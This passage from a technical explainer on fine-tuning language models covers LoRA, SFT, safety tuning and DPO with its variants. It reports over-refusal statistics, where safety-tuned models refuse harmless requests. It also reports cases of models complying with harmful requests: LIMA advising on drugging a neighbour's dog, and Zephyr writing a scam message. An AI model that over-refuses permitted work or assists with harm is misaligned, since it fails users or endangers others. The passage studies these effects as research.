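Here y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the example answer to prompt x, and π_θ is the probability the model assigns to each token given the prompt and the tokens before it. The dataset D pairs the ordinary requests with helpful answers and the harmful ones with refusals. A token given a probability of 90% adds 0.11 nats to the loss, one at 50% adds 0.69, and one at 1% adds 4.6. Researchers usually report the average per token, called the log loss.

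Each prompt has one target answer, and the training loss doesn't measure how good any other answer would have been. During training, the model predicts each token from the earlier tokens in the example, not from tokens it generated itself.

### How LoRA stores the change

A language model consists mostly of large matrices of weights. To each frozen matrix W that it adapts, LoRA adds the product of two thin ones:

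$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank r of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they have 131,072 weights, or 0.8% of the number in W. The fraction can be much smaller. According to Li and colleagues, adapting GPT-3 in the original LoRA paper meant training 37.7 million weights, about 0.02% of the model.

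The rank r limits how complicated the change can be. BA is a sum of r components, each made from one row of A and one column of B. Each component measures how strongly the layer's input points in one direction, then adds a proportional amount of another direction to the output. A rank-16 adapter can therefore respond to only 16 independent directions in the 4,096-dimensional input. LoRA relies on the hypothesis that fine-tuning needs only a few such directions.

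Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so their product is zero and the adapted model behaves exactly like the original until the first update. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because the update to each is proportional to the other. The constant α sets the strength of the adapter. Dividing α by the rank r turns the sum of the components into an average, so a higher rank doesn't automatically mean a bigger change.

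LoRA also reduces computation. For each N by N matrix, full fine-tuning does three multiplications of about equal size to compute the output, pass the error signal back to earlier layers, and work out how to change the weights. LoRA replaces the third with small calculations for A and B. This reduces the operations per token from 3N² to 2N² + 6Nr, or 67% of the full fine-tuning total in the example above.

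### When an adapter learns as well as full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) examines when LoRA can match full fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models using LoRA with ranks from 1 to 512, and compared them with fully fine-tuned versions. They tried a range of learning rates for every setting. The learning rate determines how far each update moves the weights, and a single rate could suit one method better than the other. For SFT they used Tulu 3, a collection of instructions with answers, and part of OpenThoughts3, which contains worked reasoning. They measured log loss and did not test the SFT models' answers.

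With a high rank, the loss fell along almost the same curve as in full fine-tuning. With a low rank, it followed that curve at first and then fell more slowly, and the slowdown came sooner at lower ranks. Thinking Machines Lab attributes the slowdown to the adapter running out of capacity. Earlier research found that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, and memorising a typical dataset takes at most about 1 bit per token. A rank-1 adapter on every layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million weights, so in principle it could store a dataset of several million tokens. This storage limit is a poor guide to how fast the adapter learns, which may be why higher ranks help even on small datasets.

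On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batches grew, and raising the rank did not help. The researchers suspect that LoRA's product of two matrices is harder to optimise than a single matrix. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, so a developer can largely avoid the problem by using them.

The choice of layers to adapt also mattered. A language model alternates between attention layers, which carry information from one token to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and contain most of the weights. The original LoRA paper recommended adapting only the attention layers. Thinking Machines Lab found this clearly worse than adapting only the feed-forward layers, even when both adapters had about 0.25 billion weights (rank 256 on attention, rank 128 on feed-forward). Adapting the attention layers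 as well as the feed-forward layers brought no further gain.

LoRA also needs a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Across 14 Llama and Qwen models, the best estimate was 9.8 times, and for runs under about 100 updates it may be closer to 15. The researchers have no adequate theory for the ratio. A developer who reuses a learning rate from full fine-tuning will probably get a poor adapter and may blame LoRA for it. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), He, Ye and colleagues compared LoRA with 20 proposed improvements in over 3,000 experiments. The learning rate mattered more than any other setting, and well-tuned ordinary LoRA matched or beat most of the variants.

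### Why reinforcement learning needs so little capacity

In SFT, every token of an example answer provides information to the model. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the update is the direction that would make the model's answer more probable, multiplied by the answer's advantage. The direction can be computed without the reward, so only the advantage carries new information about the reward. The advantage is a single number, and if it can take B distinguishable values, it carries at most log₂B bits, however long the answer is.

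Thinking Machines Lab applied this argument to a run on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each. If grading each answer right or wrong supplies one bit, the run supplies about 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has almost ten times that many weights. As the argument predicts, rank 1 matched the best accuracy of full fine-tuning, within experimental noise. On a larger and harder set of problems, Qwen3 8B learned almost identically with LoRA at different ranks and with full fine-tuning, and with both methods it began to check and revise its own reasoning.

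Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing these results, reports the same match for a rank-1 adapter on a 3-billion-parameter model over 500 training steps. It recommends rank 256 for SFT and ranks 1 to 32 for reinforcement learning.

A preference-based reward model gives a graded score instead of right or wrong, but still only one score per answer. Even if each score carried eight bits, the 256,000 answers in InstructGPT's PPO stage would supply about 2 million bits, well within a small adapter's capacity. PPO-style training can therefore use LoRA too. The experiments did not test RLHF directly, since they rewarded correct mathematics and used an algorithm without a value model.

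### Seventy-two comparisons, all in favour of full fine-tuning

A year later, a study at the AI infrastructure company Baseten seemed to contradict this. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on nine Qwen3 and Llama models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, using four customers' datasets and two batch sizes. Each run made one pass over 5,000 examples, and the adapters had a rank of 64. In all 72 matched pairs, full fine-tuning had the same or a lower loss on held-out examples than LoRA.

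But the difference was small. LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the untuned model. With fixed default settings, the average gap shrank from 0.008 nats per token in the smallest Qwen model to 0.003 in the largest. A gap of 0.008 means the LoRA model gives the correct token a probability about 0.8% lower in relative terms, such as 49.6% instead of 50%.

The two results are compatible. Thinking Machines Lab compared whole learning curves, where a difference of a few thousandths of a nat would be hard to see. Its smallest model did slightly better with LoRA on one dataset and slightly worse on the other, perhaps by chance. O'Neill and colleagues repeated a matched comparison enough times to see that a tiny difference nearly always had the same sign. The 72 pairs share models and data, so they are not independent trials, but the direction of the difference is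 hard to dispute.

Other choices made a bigger difference. On Qwen3 8B, keeping LoRA's learning rate constant instead of decaying it raised the loss by 0.045 nats. Reducing the rank from 64 to 8 added 0.006 to 0.010 nats, while increasing it from 64 to 128 changed the loss by less than 0.001. By the bit count above, a rank-8 adapter should have had ample room for the smaller of the two datasets in that test, so limited capacity cannot fully explain the higher loss at rank 8. The researchers did not adjust the learning rate for each rank, which may account for some of the increase.

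They also found that LoRA's best learning rate was about 33 times that of full fine-tuning, whereas Thinking Machines Lab found a ratio of ten. The figure of 33 is imprecise, because they tested rates in roughly threefold steps and the loss was nearly flat around the best rate. Their runs were also short, with only 78 updates for 5,000 examples at a batch size of 64, and the ratio seems to be higher in short runs.

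Although LoRA requires less computation in theory, each update in these runs took almost as long as in full fine-tuning, evidently because other work limited the speed. Its practical advantage was lower memory use.

### What log loss leaves out

A low loss means that the model gives high probabilities to the words of the example answers, but it may still behave badly when it writes its own. Suppose two models differ only at the start of a 300-token refusal, where one gives "cannot" a probability of 55% and the other 45%. Their average loss on it differs by 0.0007 nats per token, much less than the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. But if both models always choose the most probable word, the first may refuse and the second may comply. Neither study measured refusals, so the loss figures don't show whether an adapter learns them as well as full fine-tuning does.

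O'Neill and colleagues compared loss with answer quality, using evaluations built with the customers. Among runs with the same model, dataset and method, lower loss generally went with better answers. This pattern did not hold across model families. Before fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of the same size on some tasks, yet scored worse.

Held-out loss also stopped tracking task scores over repeated passes through the data. It began to rise after about two passes, and by the eighth it was 40–120% higher on the harder tasks, while scores on the trained task held steady or rose. Zhou, Liu and colleagues at Meta had seen the same in their 2023 experiment *LIMA*, and chose which checkpoint to keep by reading the model's answers. InstructGPT's SFT model had also kept improving long after its loss suggested overfitting.

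LoRA scored at least as well as full fine-tuning on the target tasks, and clearly better on one customer's task. These scores favour any method that fits the data closely, because a model had revised each training answer until it passed the same evaluation. As a check, the researchers also ran IFEval, which tests how well a model follows explicit instructions. Qwen3 8B scored 0.78 before training, 0.73 after two passes of full fine-tuning on one customer's support data, and 0.34 after eight. LoRA lowered the score by about as much. A model can therefore improve at its new task while getting worse at following other instructions.

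### Does LoRA forget less?

LoRA is usually thought to protect what a model already knows. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) reports that adapters preserved more of the model's earlier abilities than full fine-tuning did, but fell behind it when the new dataset was very large, as in pretraining. Full fine-tuning changed the weights by matrices with 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter, so fine-tuning is not naturally low-rank. However, a low-rank change does nearly as well on the modest datasets used in post-training.

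Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, agree that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning, but found that it changes the weights differently. They used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into separate directions and ranks them by strength. They found strong new directions, which they call "intruder dimensions", in the matrices after LoRA training but not after full fine-tuning.

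To find out whether these directions cause forgetting, the team weakened them after training and left the rest of the model unchanged. The model became significantly better at predicting text like that seen in pretraining, and lost very little on its new task. Most of the forgetting therefore came from the intruder dimensions, and a developer can reverse part of it without retraining. When someone fine-tunes the same model on one task after another, intruder dimensions accumulate, and LoRA models tended to do worse.

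O'Neill and colleagues, by contrast, saw no advantage for LoRA on IFEval. Predicting pretraining text and following explicit instructions are different abilities, and training on a single narrow task may damage instruction following whichever weights it changes. A developer can detach the adapter to get the original model back, but LoRA doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its other skills while the adapter is attached. More data works better than more passes over the same data. When O'Neill and colleagues replaced repeated passes through 5,000 examples with fresh examples, the loss fell in all 12 comparisons.

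### How much a thousand examples can teach

If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, a small set of good demonstrations should be enough to align a model. To test this in *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and wrote most of the others themselves in the uniform tone of a helpful assistant. They also marked the end of each turn with a special token so the model would learn when to stop.

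People then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of the leading assistants of April 2023. They judged LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and as good as or better than that of an OpenAI model trained with RLHF 65% of the time. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 machine-written examples. The researchers read 50 of LIMA's answers more closely and judged that 44 met the prompt's requirements and 25 were excellent.

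Smaller experiments suggested why so few examples were enough. With a 7-billion-parameter model, filtering the examples for quality raised the average score by half a point on a six-point scale, and varied prompts worked better than a set of uniform "how to" questions. Multiplying the number of examples by up to 16 made no difference. Adding 30 example conversations to the original 1,000 examples raised the share of excellent replies in multi-turn chats from 45% to 76%. A small amount of training data can therefore fix URIAL's weakness on second turns.

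The preference scores overstate what LIMA learned, because comparisons can reward style over accuracy. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, a model trained on the LIMA examples won more comparisons on school mathematics than one trained on 1,000 mathematics examples, although many of its answers were wrong. Zhou and colleagues also say that LIMA was less robust than commercial assistants, and that an unlucky choice of tokens could produce a weak answer.

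Only 13 of LIMA's training examples dealt with harmful requests. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It did worst when the intent was implicit. A user who planned to drug a neighbour's barking dog received advice on a suitable medicine and how to give it.

### Adding a few hundred safety demonstrations

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested how many refusals a model needs in its training data. They trained LoRA adapters on three base models with 20,000 ordinary instructions and up to 2,000 harmful ones, which were paired with safe responses, mostly refusals, written by GPT-3.5. The adapters had a rank of 4 and, in the LLaMA models, covered only part of the attention layers. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the adapter had about 2 million weights, or 0.03% of the model.

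Even a tiny adapter can easily teach a model to refuse requests, but teaching it to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones is harder. Without safety examples in its fine-tuning data, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 100 safety examples made its responses less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 improved them substantially, with little change in scores on standard benchmarks. With 2,000, the model responded overcautiously to more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest.

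The refusals also depended on how the request was phrased. Models that had learned from questions, such as how to break into a house, complied more often when a similar request was phrased as an instruction to write a guide. A developer who wants a model to refuse both forms should include both in the training data.

### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones that share their wording. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request for help creating a fake testimonial video. Training the model to refuse it links refusal to "fake", but also to "create a video" and "can you help me". To measure the effect, they rewrote the harmful requests in their training data to be harmless while keeping as much of the wording as possible. A Llama 3 model whose refusal behaviour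 had previously been removed refused 4% of the rewritten requests before training and all of them after training only on refusals. Adding ordinary instructions to the training data lowered this to 71%.

A small set of well-chosen harmless examples reduced over-refusal much more than a large set of ordinary ones. When Xue and colleagues added about 22,000 ordinary instructions, the Llama model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems. When they instead added 248 harmless requests built from the wording of the harmful ones, it refused 1%. On a hard test of over-refusal, the rate fell from nearly 100% but was still 59%. Compliance with harmful requests also rose, from 1% to 8% on one benchmark. The team detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so the figures miss refusals worded differently.

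Fixed refusal phrases make the problem worse. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Kim and Kim split each refusal into an opening statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and an explanation of the harm. They trained LoRA adapters on four base models with 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests. The requests stayed the same, and only the form of the response varied. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

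| Response to harmful requests in training | Complies with safe XSTest prompts | Complies with malicious instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement and explanation | 39% | 2% |
| Refusal statement alone | 48% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!" and explanation | 44% | 4% |
| Refusal statement in 15 wordings, and explanation | 55% | 2% |
| Explanation alone | 71% | 6% |
| Explanation that names the request | 80% | 5% |

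Even a polite, neutral opening did almost as much damage as a refusal statement. The repetition itself seems harmful, probably because the model learns to produce the fixed opening whenever a request contains an alarming word. In a further test, Kim and Kim used the refusal statement only for training requests containing one particular word. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless requests about shooting fell from 88% to 72%. It stayed at 88% or above when they attached the statement to other words.

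A developer can thus reduce over-refusal, with a small loss of safety, by changing the style of refusal in the training examples. The model then explains the danger instead of apologising. The same change also worked without training. When Kim and Kim put explanations without refusal statements into a URIAL prompt, Llama complied with 81% of safe prompts, compared with 52% when the prompt contained both.

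*Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024) disputes that refusal examples are the cause of over-refusal. It reports that over-refusal grew during training, both with the data of Bianchi and colleagues and with its own method. This is good evidence that refusal examples are not the only cause, but their wording may still matter, and Kim and Kim tested that more directly. Even Kim and Kim's best version failed to comply fully with a fifth of the safe prompts.

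The balance between harmful and harmless examples also matters. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tested different mixtures and settled on 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 examples to reduce over-refusal. These numbers suit one model and dataset, but the mixture has far more examples against over-refusal than early safety data, which included only a handful of borderline examples.

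### What imitation cannot convey

SFT copies format and refusal wording readily because they recur. If 256 answers begin with the same apology, the model trains on that sentence 256 times, while the facts in those answers appear only once or twice. Research reviewed by He and colleagues found that LoRA concentrates its changes in places such as the beginnings of sentences, where Lin and colleagues also saw base and instruct models differ most.

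Preferences between acceptable answers are a different matter. Suppose that 60% of the people writing demonstrations would answer a prompt with a long list and 40% with a short paragraph. If p is the model's probability of writing the list, its expected loss is

$$-0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p)$$

if we treat each kind of answer as a single choice. The loss is lowest at p = 0.6, so the model learns to write the list 60% of the time. This remains true even if every reader, the writers included, would prefer the paragraph on seeing both. SFT teaches the model how often people write each kind of answer, which need not match how much they like it.

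With one demonstration per prompt, the model learns even less about the alternatives. Training makes the demonstration more probable at the expense of all other answers, without distinguishing excellent ones from nonsense. A developer can improve the demonstrations, as Zhou and colleagues did, but someone has to write or find the better answers. People can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to write either, and SFT cannot use that judgement.

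## How DPO removes the reward model

PPO uses such judgements through a reward model, whereas DPO trains the language model on them directly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derives the DPO loss from the same KL-penalised objective that PPO maximises.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

For a prompt x, a reward r and a penalty weight β, one policy maximises the expected reward minus the KL penalty:

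$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model writes a long list 60% of the time and a short paragraph 40% of the time, and the paragraph's reward is one point higher. SFT on the same writers' demonstrations would leave the paragraph's share at 40%. The best policy writes the paragraph 64% of the time with β at 1, 83% with β at 0.5, and over 99.9% with β at 0.1.

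Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the proof in small steps. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and the quantity to minimise becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right] = \text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) - \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the minimum is at π = π*.

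Nobody can use this formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ answers of 200 tokens alone. But the formula also works backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\Delta^*(y) + \log Z(x)\big], \qquad \Delta^*(y) = \log \pi^*(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here Δ*(y) is the change in the answer's log-probability from the reference model to the best policy. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels:

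$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta^*(y_w) - \Delta^*(y_l)]\big)$$

The reward and the impossible sum have both gone. What remains is to put the model in training, π_θ, in place of π* and use the same kind of loss as for a reward model:

$$\text{loss}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

Δ_θ(y) is the change in the answer's log-probability from the reference model to the model in training. Researchers call this change, multiplied by β, the implicit reward, and it replaces the reward model's score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that DPO still involves reward modelling, since the language model itself serves as the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can represent any reward function, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt,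 and such a shift changes neither the preferences nor the best policy.

However, DPO's equivalence with RLHF holds at the optimum, which training doesn't reach in practice. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note that nothing enforces the KL constraint during training, and give this as one reason DPO overfits easily.

### One training step, and what β does

For each pair, the model in training and the frozen reference model compute the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers by adding up the log-probabilities of their tokens. The loss is calculated from these four numbers, and one backward pass updates the weights. This takes two models instead of PPO's four, and neither has to generate answers. The reference model's log-probabilities never change, so a developer can compute them before training starts and then unload that model. Lambert says this halves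 peak memory use compared with a simple implementation.

The table shows the loss for one pair with β at 0.1. The changes are in natural-log units (nats), relative to the reference model.

| | Start of training | Chosen up, rejected down | Both down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in chosen answer's log-probability | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Change in rejected answer's log-probability | 0 | −5 | −10 |
| Gap between the changes | 0 | 7 | 8 |
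| β × gap | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Implied probability that people prefer the chosen answer | 50% | 67% | 69% |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.403 | 0.371 |

At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is log 2 whatever the answers are. In the next column, the chosen answer becomes about 7 times as probable and the rejected one about 1/150 as probable. Developers want both changes, and the loss falls to 0.403.

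β sets the exchange rate between changes in log-probability and points of reward. At 0.1, the gap has to reach 10 nats to count as one point. For the model to imply that people prefer the chosen answer 90% of the time, it needs a gap of 22 nats, compared with 4.4 nats when β is 0.5. A lower β therefore lets the model move further from the reference before the loss levels off.

The size of each update also depends on the pair. DPO raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and it weights the update by β times the implied probability of the wrong preference. That probability is 50% at the start and 33% once the gap is 7, so pairs the model already ranks correctly gradually lose influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

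### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

In the last column of the table, the chosen answer has fallen to about a seventh of its original probability. But the loss is lower than in the previous column, because it depends only on the gap between the two answers, and the rejected answer has fallen even further. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking DPO* that the loss can reach its minimum as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, almost regardless of what happens to the chosen answer.

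Probabilities over all answers must add up to 1, so if both answers in a pair become less likely, others become more likely, and the DPO loss does not determine which. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen answer's probability. It is harmless if the probability goes to equally good answers, but they found that it can also go to answers with the opposite meaning.

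Their simplest experiment used one-token answers to a single prompt, which asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. They trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never". On average over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but the gains went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

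The difference comes from how similar the two answers are. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing its internal state with a vector stored for that token. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the state along the difference between their two vectors. Whatever the vectors have in common, presumably including the negative meaning, cancels out, and the remaining direction may point towards the vector for "Yes".

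For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measured similarity with a score based on the model's internal representations of the two answers. They ran DPO on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The more similar the answers in each pair were, the more the probability of the chosen answers fell, while training on the least similar pairs raised it. The number of differing words or characters did not predict the effect.

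### How preference training can undo refusals

The same mechanism can make a model refuse less even when it is trained to refuse more. Razin and colleagues had two instruct models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, each write two answers to every prompt in a set of unsafe prompts. A judge model marked refusals as preferable to compliance, and a reward model broke ties. Both models already refused most of the prompts, so over 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

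After DPO on these pairs, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Lowering the probability of one refusal in a pair also lowered the probability of the other, and the models complied more often instead. Training on pairs of two compliant answers also reduced the refusal rate.

Adding an SFT term for the chosen answers to the loss prevented the fall. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers worked better and raised the refusal rate above its starting level. Most of these pairs contained one refusal and one compliant answer. These results favor pairing a refusal with a compliant answer rather than with a slightly worse refusal.

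The training data in this experiment contained only unsafe prompts, but developers don't normally use DPO this way. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless in general instruction following, because DPO works well there. Still, the two models generated the pairs themselves and a standard pipeline labelled them, so a developer could easily build such a dataset by accident.

The SFT term can also dominate training. Cho and colleagues calculate that with common settings (β of 0.1 and an SFT weight of 1), it pushes up the chosen answer's probability at least ten times as hard as DPO does, which can take the model far from the reference. Their alternative, Bounded DPO, mixes some of the reference model's probability into the rejected answer's, so that driving the rejected answer's probability towards zero stops helping.

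### Zephyr-7B

A team at Hugging Face released Zephyr-7B in October 2023, and the model made DPO popular. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) followed the three stages of InstructGPT without human labelling. The team started from the base version of Mistral 7B and took both the demonstrations and the preferences from other language models.

The demonstrations came from UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. A first model trained on all of them made mistakes with capital letters and began answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when the user asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitals, filtered out unhelpful answers and kept about 200,000 dialogues.

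The preferences came from UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from different models. GPT-4 had scored the answers on criteria such as honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. The team marked the highest-scoring answer as chosen and picked one of the other three at random as rejected, because always taking the worst would have made the pairs too easy to tell apart.

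A training run typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs, or 32 to 64 GPU-hours. The team updated all the weights but expected LoRA to give similar results. β was 0.1, and the peak learning rate for DPO was 40 times lower than for SFT.

Tunstall and colleagues trained four versions, with one pass over each dataset, to see what each stage contributed. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates against an older OpenAI model.

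| Training on Mistral 7B | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then SFT on the chosen UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.1% |

The bottom two rows use the same prompts and chosen answers. SFT, which imitates those answers, lowered the scores, while DPO, which contrasts them with rejected ones, raised the MT-Bench score by 0.36. The gain therefore came from the comparison, not from better examples. On AlpacaEval, the difference between SFT and DPO is well within the margin of error.

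DPO alone failed because the model had not learned when to stop, which SFT teaches easily. In a sample conversation, the model solved a riddle about overtaking someone in a race, then kept printing the markers that open each speaker's turn. DPO therefore replaces the reward model and PPO, but not SFT.

The released Zephyr model was trained with three passes of DPO and scored 7.34 on MT-Bench and 90.6% on AlpacaEval. Llama 2 Chat, which has ten times as many parameters and was trained with RLHF on human preferences, scored 6.86 and 92.7%. After one pass, Zephyr already ranked its training pairs almost perfectly, a clear sign of overfitting, yet further passes improved its answers. The scores probably overstate Zephyr's quality, because GPT-4 both supplied the training preferences and judged the answers. Tunstall and colleagues warn that GPT-4 favours long answers and models trained on its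 own output. Zephyr was still much weaker than the commercial models of the time at mathematics and coding.

Tunstall and colleagues said they had set safety aside and aimed only at helpfulness. GPT-4's criteria did little to encourage refusals, and the sample answers are consistent with this. When asked for a scam text message, both the SFT and DPO models wrote one, though the DPO model added a disclaimer that it was for educational purposes. When a user asked to be roasted, the SFT model insulted them, while the DPO model offered constructive criticism. DPO had made the tone more polite without teaching the model to decline. The team thought that adding adversarial prompts to the DPO data would probably help.

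### What IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO change

The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training can widen it without limit when the data always favour the same answer. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) instead penalises the squared distance between the gap and a target of 1/(2β), which is 5 nats when β is 0.1. The gaps of 7 and 8 in the earlier table exceed that target, so IPO would narrow them.

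Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains on individual answers labeled good or bad, rather than on pairs. Many chat products collect such labels as thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. KTO keeps the reference model, and its loss treats good and bad answers asymmetrically. The asymmetry follows a finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size.

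Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) combines SFT and preference training in one stage, without a reference model. Its loss is the SFT loss on the chosen answer plus a term that shrinks as the odds of the chosen answer rise relative to those of the rejected one. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) also drops the reference model. It scores each answer by the model's own average log-probability per token, rather than by the change in log-probability from a reference model. It uses an average because a long answer has a lower total log-probability than a short one just from having more tokens. SimPO also requires the chosen answer's score to exceed the rejected answer's by a set margin, γ.

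### Is any variant consistently better?

Papers that introduce a variant usually report that it beats DPO, and some of these results are now widely accepted. Raheja and Pochhi, for example, take it as given that SimPO outperforms DPO and ask why. Two controlled comparisons suggest that whether a variant beats DPO depends on the model, the task and the settings.

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods, not including KTO, that were tuned equally thoroughly, with at least six values of β and four learning rates tried for each. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same two datasets as Zephyr and tested it on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult prompts with a GPT model as judge. The SFT model won 2.6% of its comparisons. DPO raised this to 19.0%, IPO to 19.1%, ORPO to 20.9% and SimPO to 21.5%,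 each with a margin of error of about two points. All four methods gained at least 16 points over the SFT model and scored within 2.5 points of each other. With Mistral 7B, SimPO did best on ArenaHard but IPO did best on AlpacaEval 2. On an easier task, summarising Reddit posts with a 3-billion-parameter model, all four won between 90% and 92% of comparisons.

ORPO did well here only after Gorbatovski and colleagues gave up its most distinctive feature, one-stage training, by moving SFT into a separate stage. They also added a β setting. In an earlier test on AlpacaEval 2, the original one-stage version won 14.8% of comparisons. With a separate SFT stage, it won 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%.

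A larger difference appeared between methods that compare the two answers and methods that push the chosen one up and the rejected one down independently. The four independent methods scored only 13.5% to 17.3% on ArenaHard. One of them, Cal-DPO, scored 15.2% even though Lambert lists it as a remedy for likelihood displacement, so keeping the chosen answer's probability up evidently doesn't guarantee better answers.

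Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested DPO and 19 variants on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with five runs each on grade-school mathematics. No variant was significantly better than DPO after correction for the number of comparisons. ORPO came closest, solving 53.9% of problems against DPO's 49.8%. DPO's own results varied by more than two points from run to run, so a test with five runs could easily miss a real gain of that size. SimPO was significantly worse than DPO, at 38.2%.

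The order reversed with the 7-billion-parameter version of the model and LoRA. SimPO came first with 85.8%, followed by DPO (83.9%), IPO (81.4%) and KTO (80.2%). SimPO led partly because its answers were the most likely to follow the format the automatic marker required. A software bug made repeated runs at this size identical, so each figure effectively comes from a single run.

Li used default settings instead of tuning each method, and the defaults for SimPO look unsuitable. SimPO ran with β at 0.1, like DPO, but it averages log-probabilities over tokens, so the differences it compares are much smaller. At that β, a lead of half a nat per token for the preferred response would count as only 0.05 towards a target margin of 0.5. This may have contributed to SimPO's poor result on the small model, though it still did best on the large one.

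Some newer variants make more modest claims. Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, report that their method is less sensitive to β than DPO and SimPO, which would be useful if confirmed. According to *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), a model trained with the best combination of β and learning rate would beat one trained with the worst about 84.5% of the time. This is a larger gap than DPO's improvement over the SFT model, which corresponds to a win rate of 73.3%. Good settings also did not transfer reliably to other model sizes or datasets. A researcher who tunes a new variant carefully but runs DPO with settings borrowed from another model can therefore find that the variant is clearly ahead even if the two losses are equally good.

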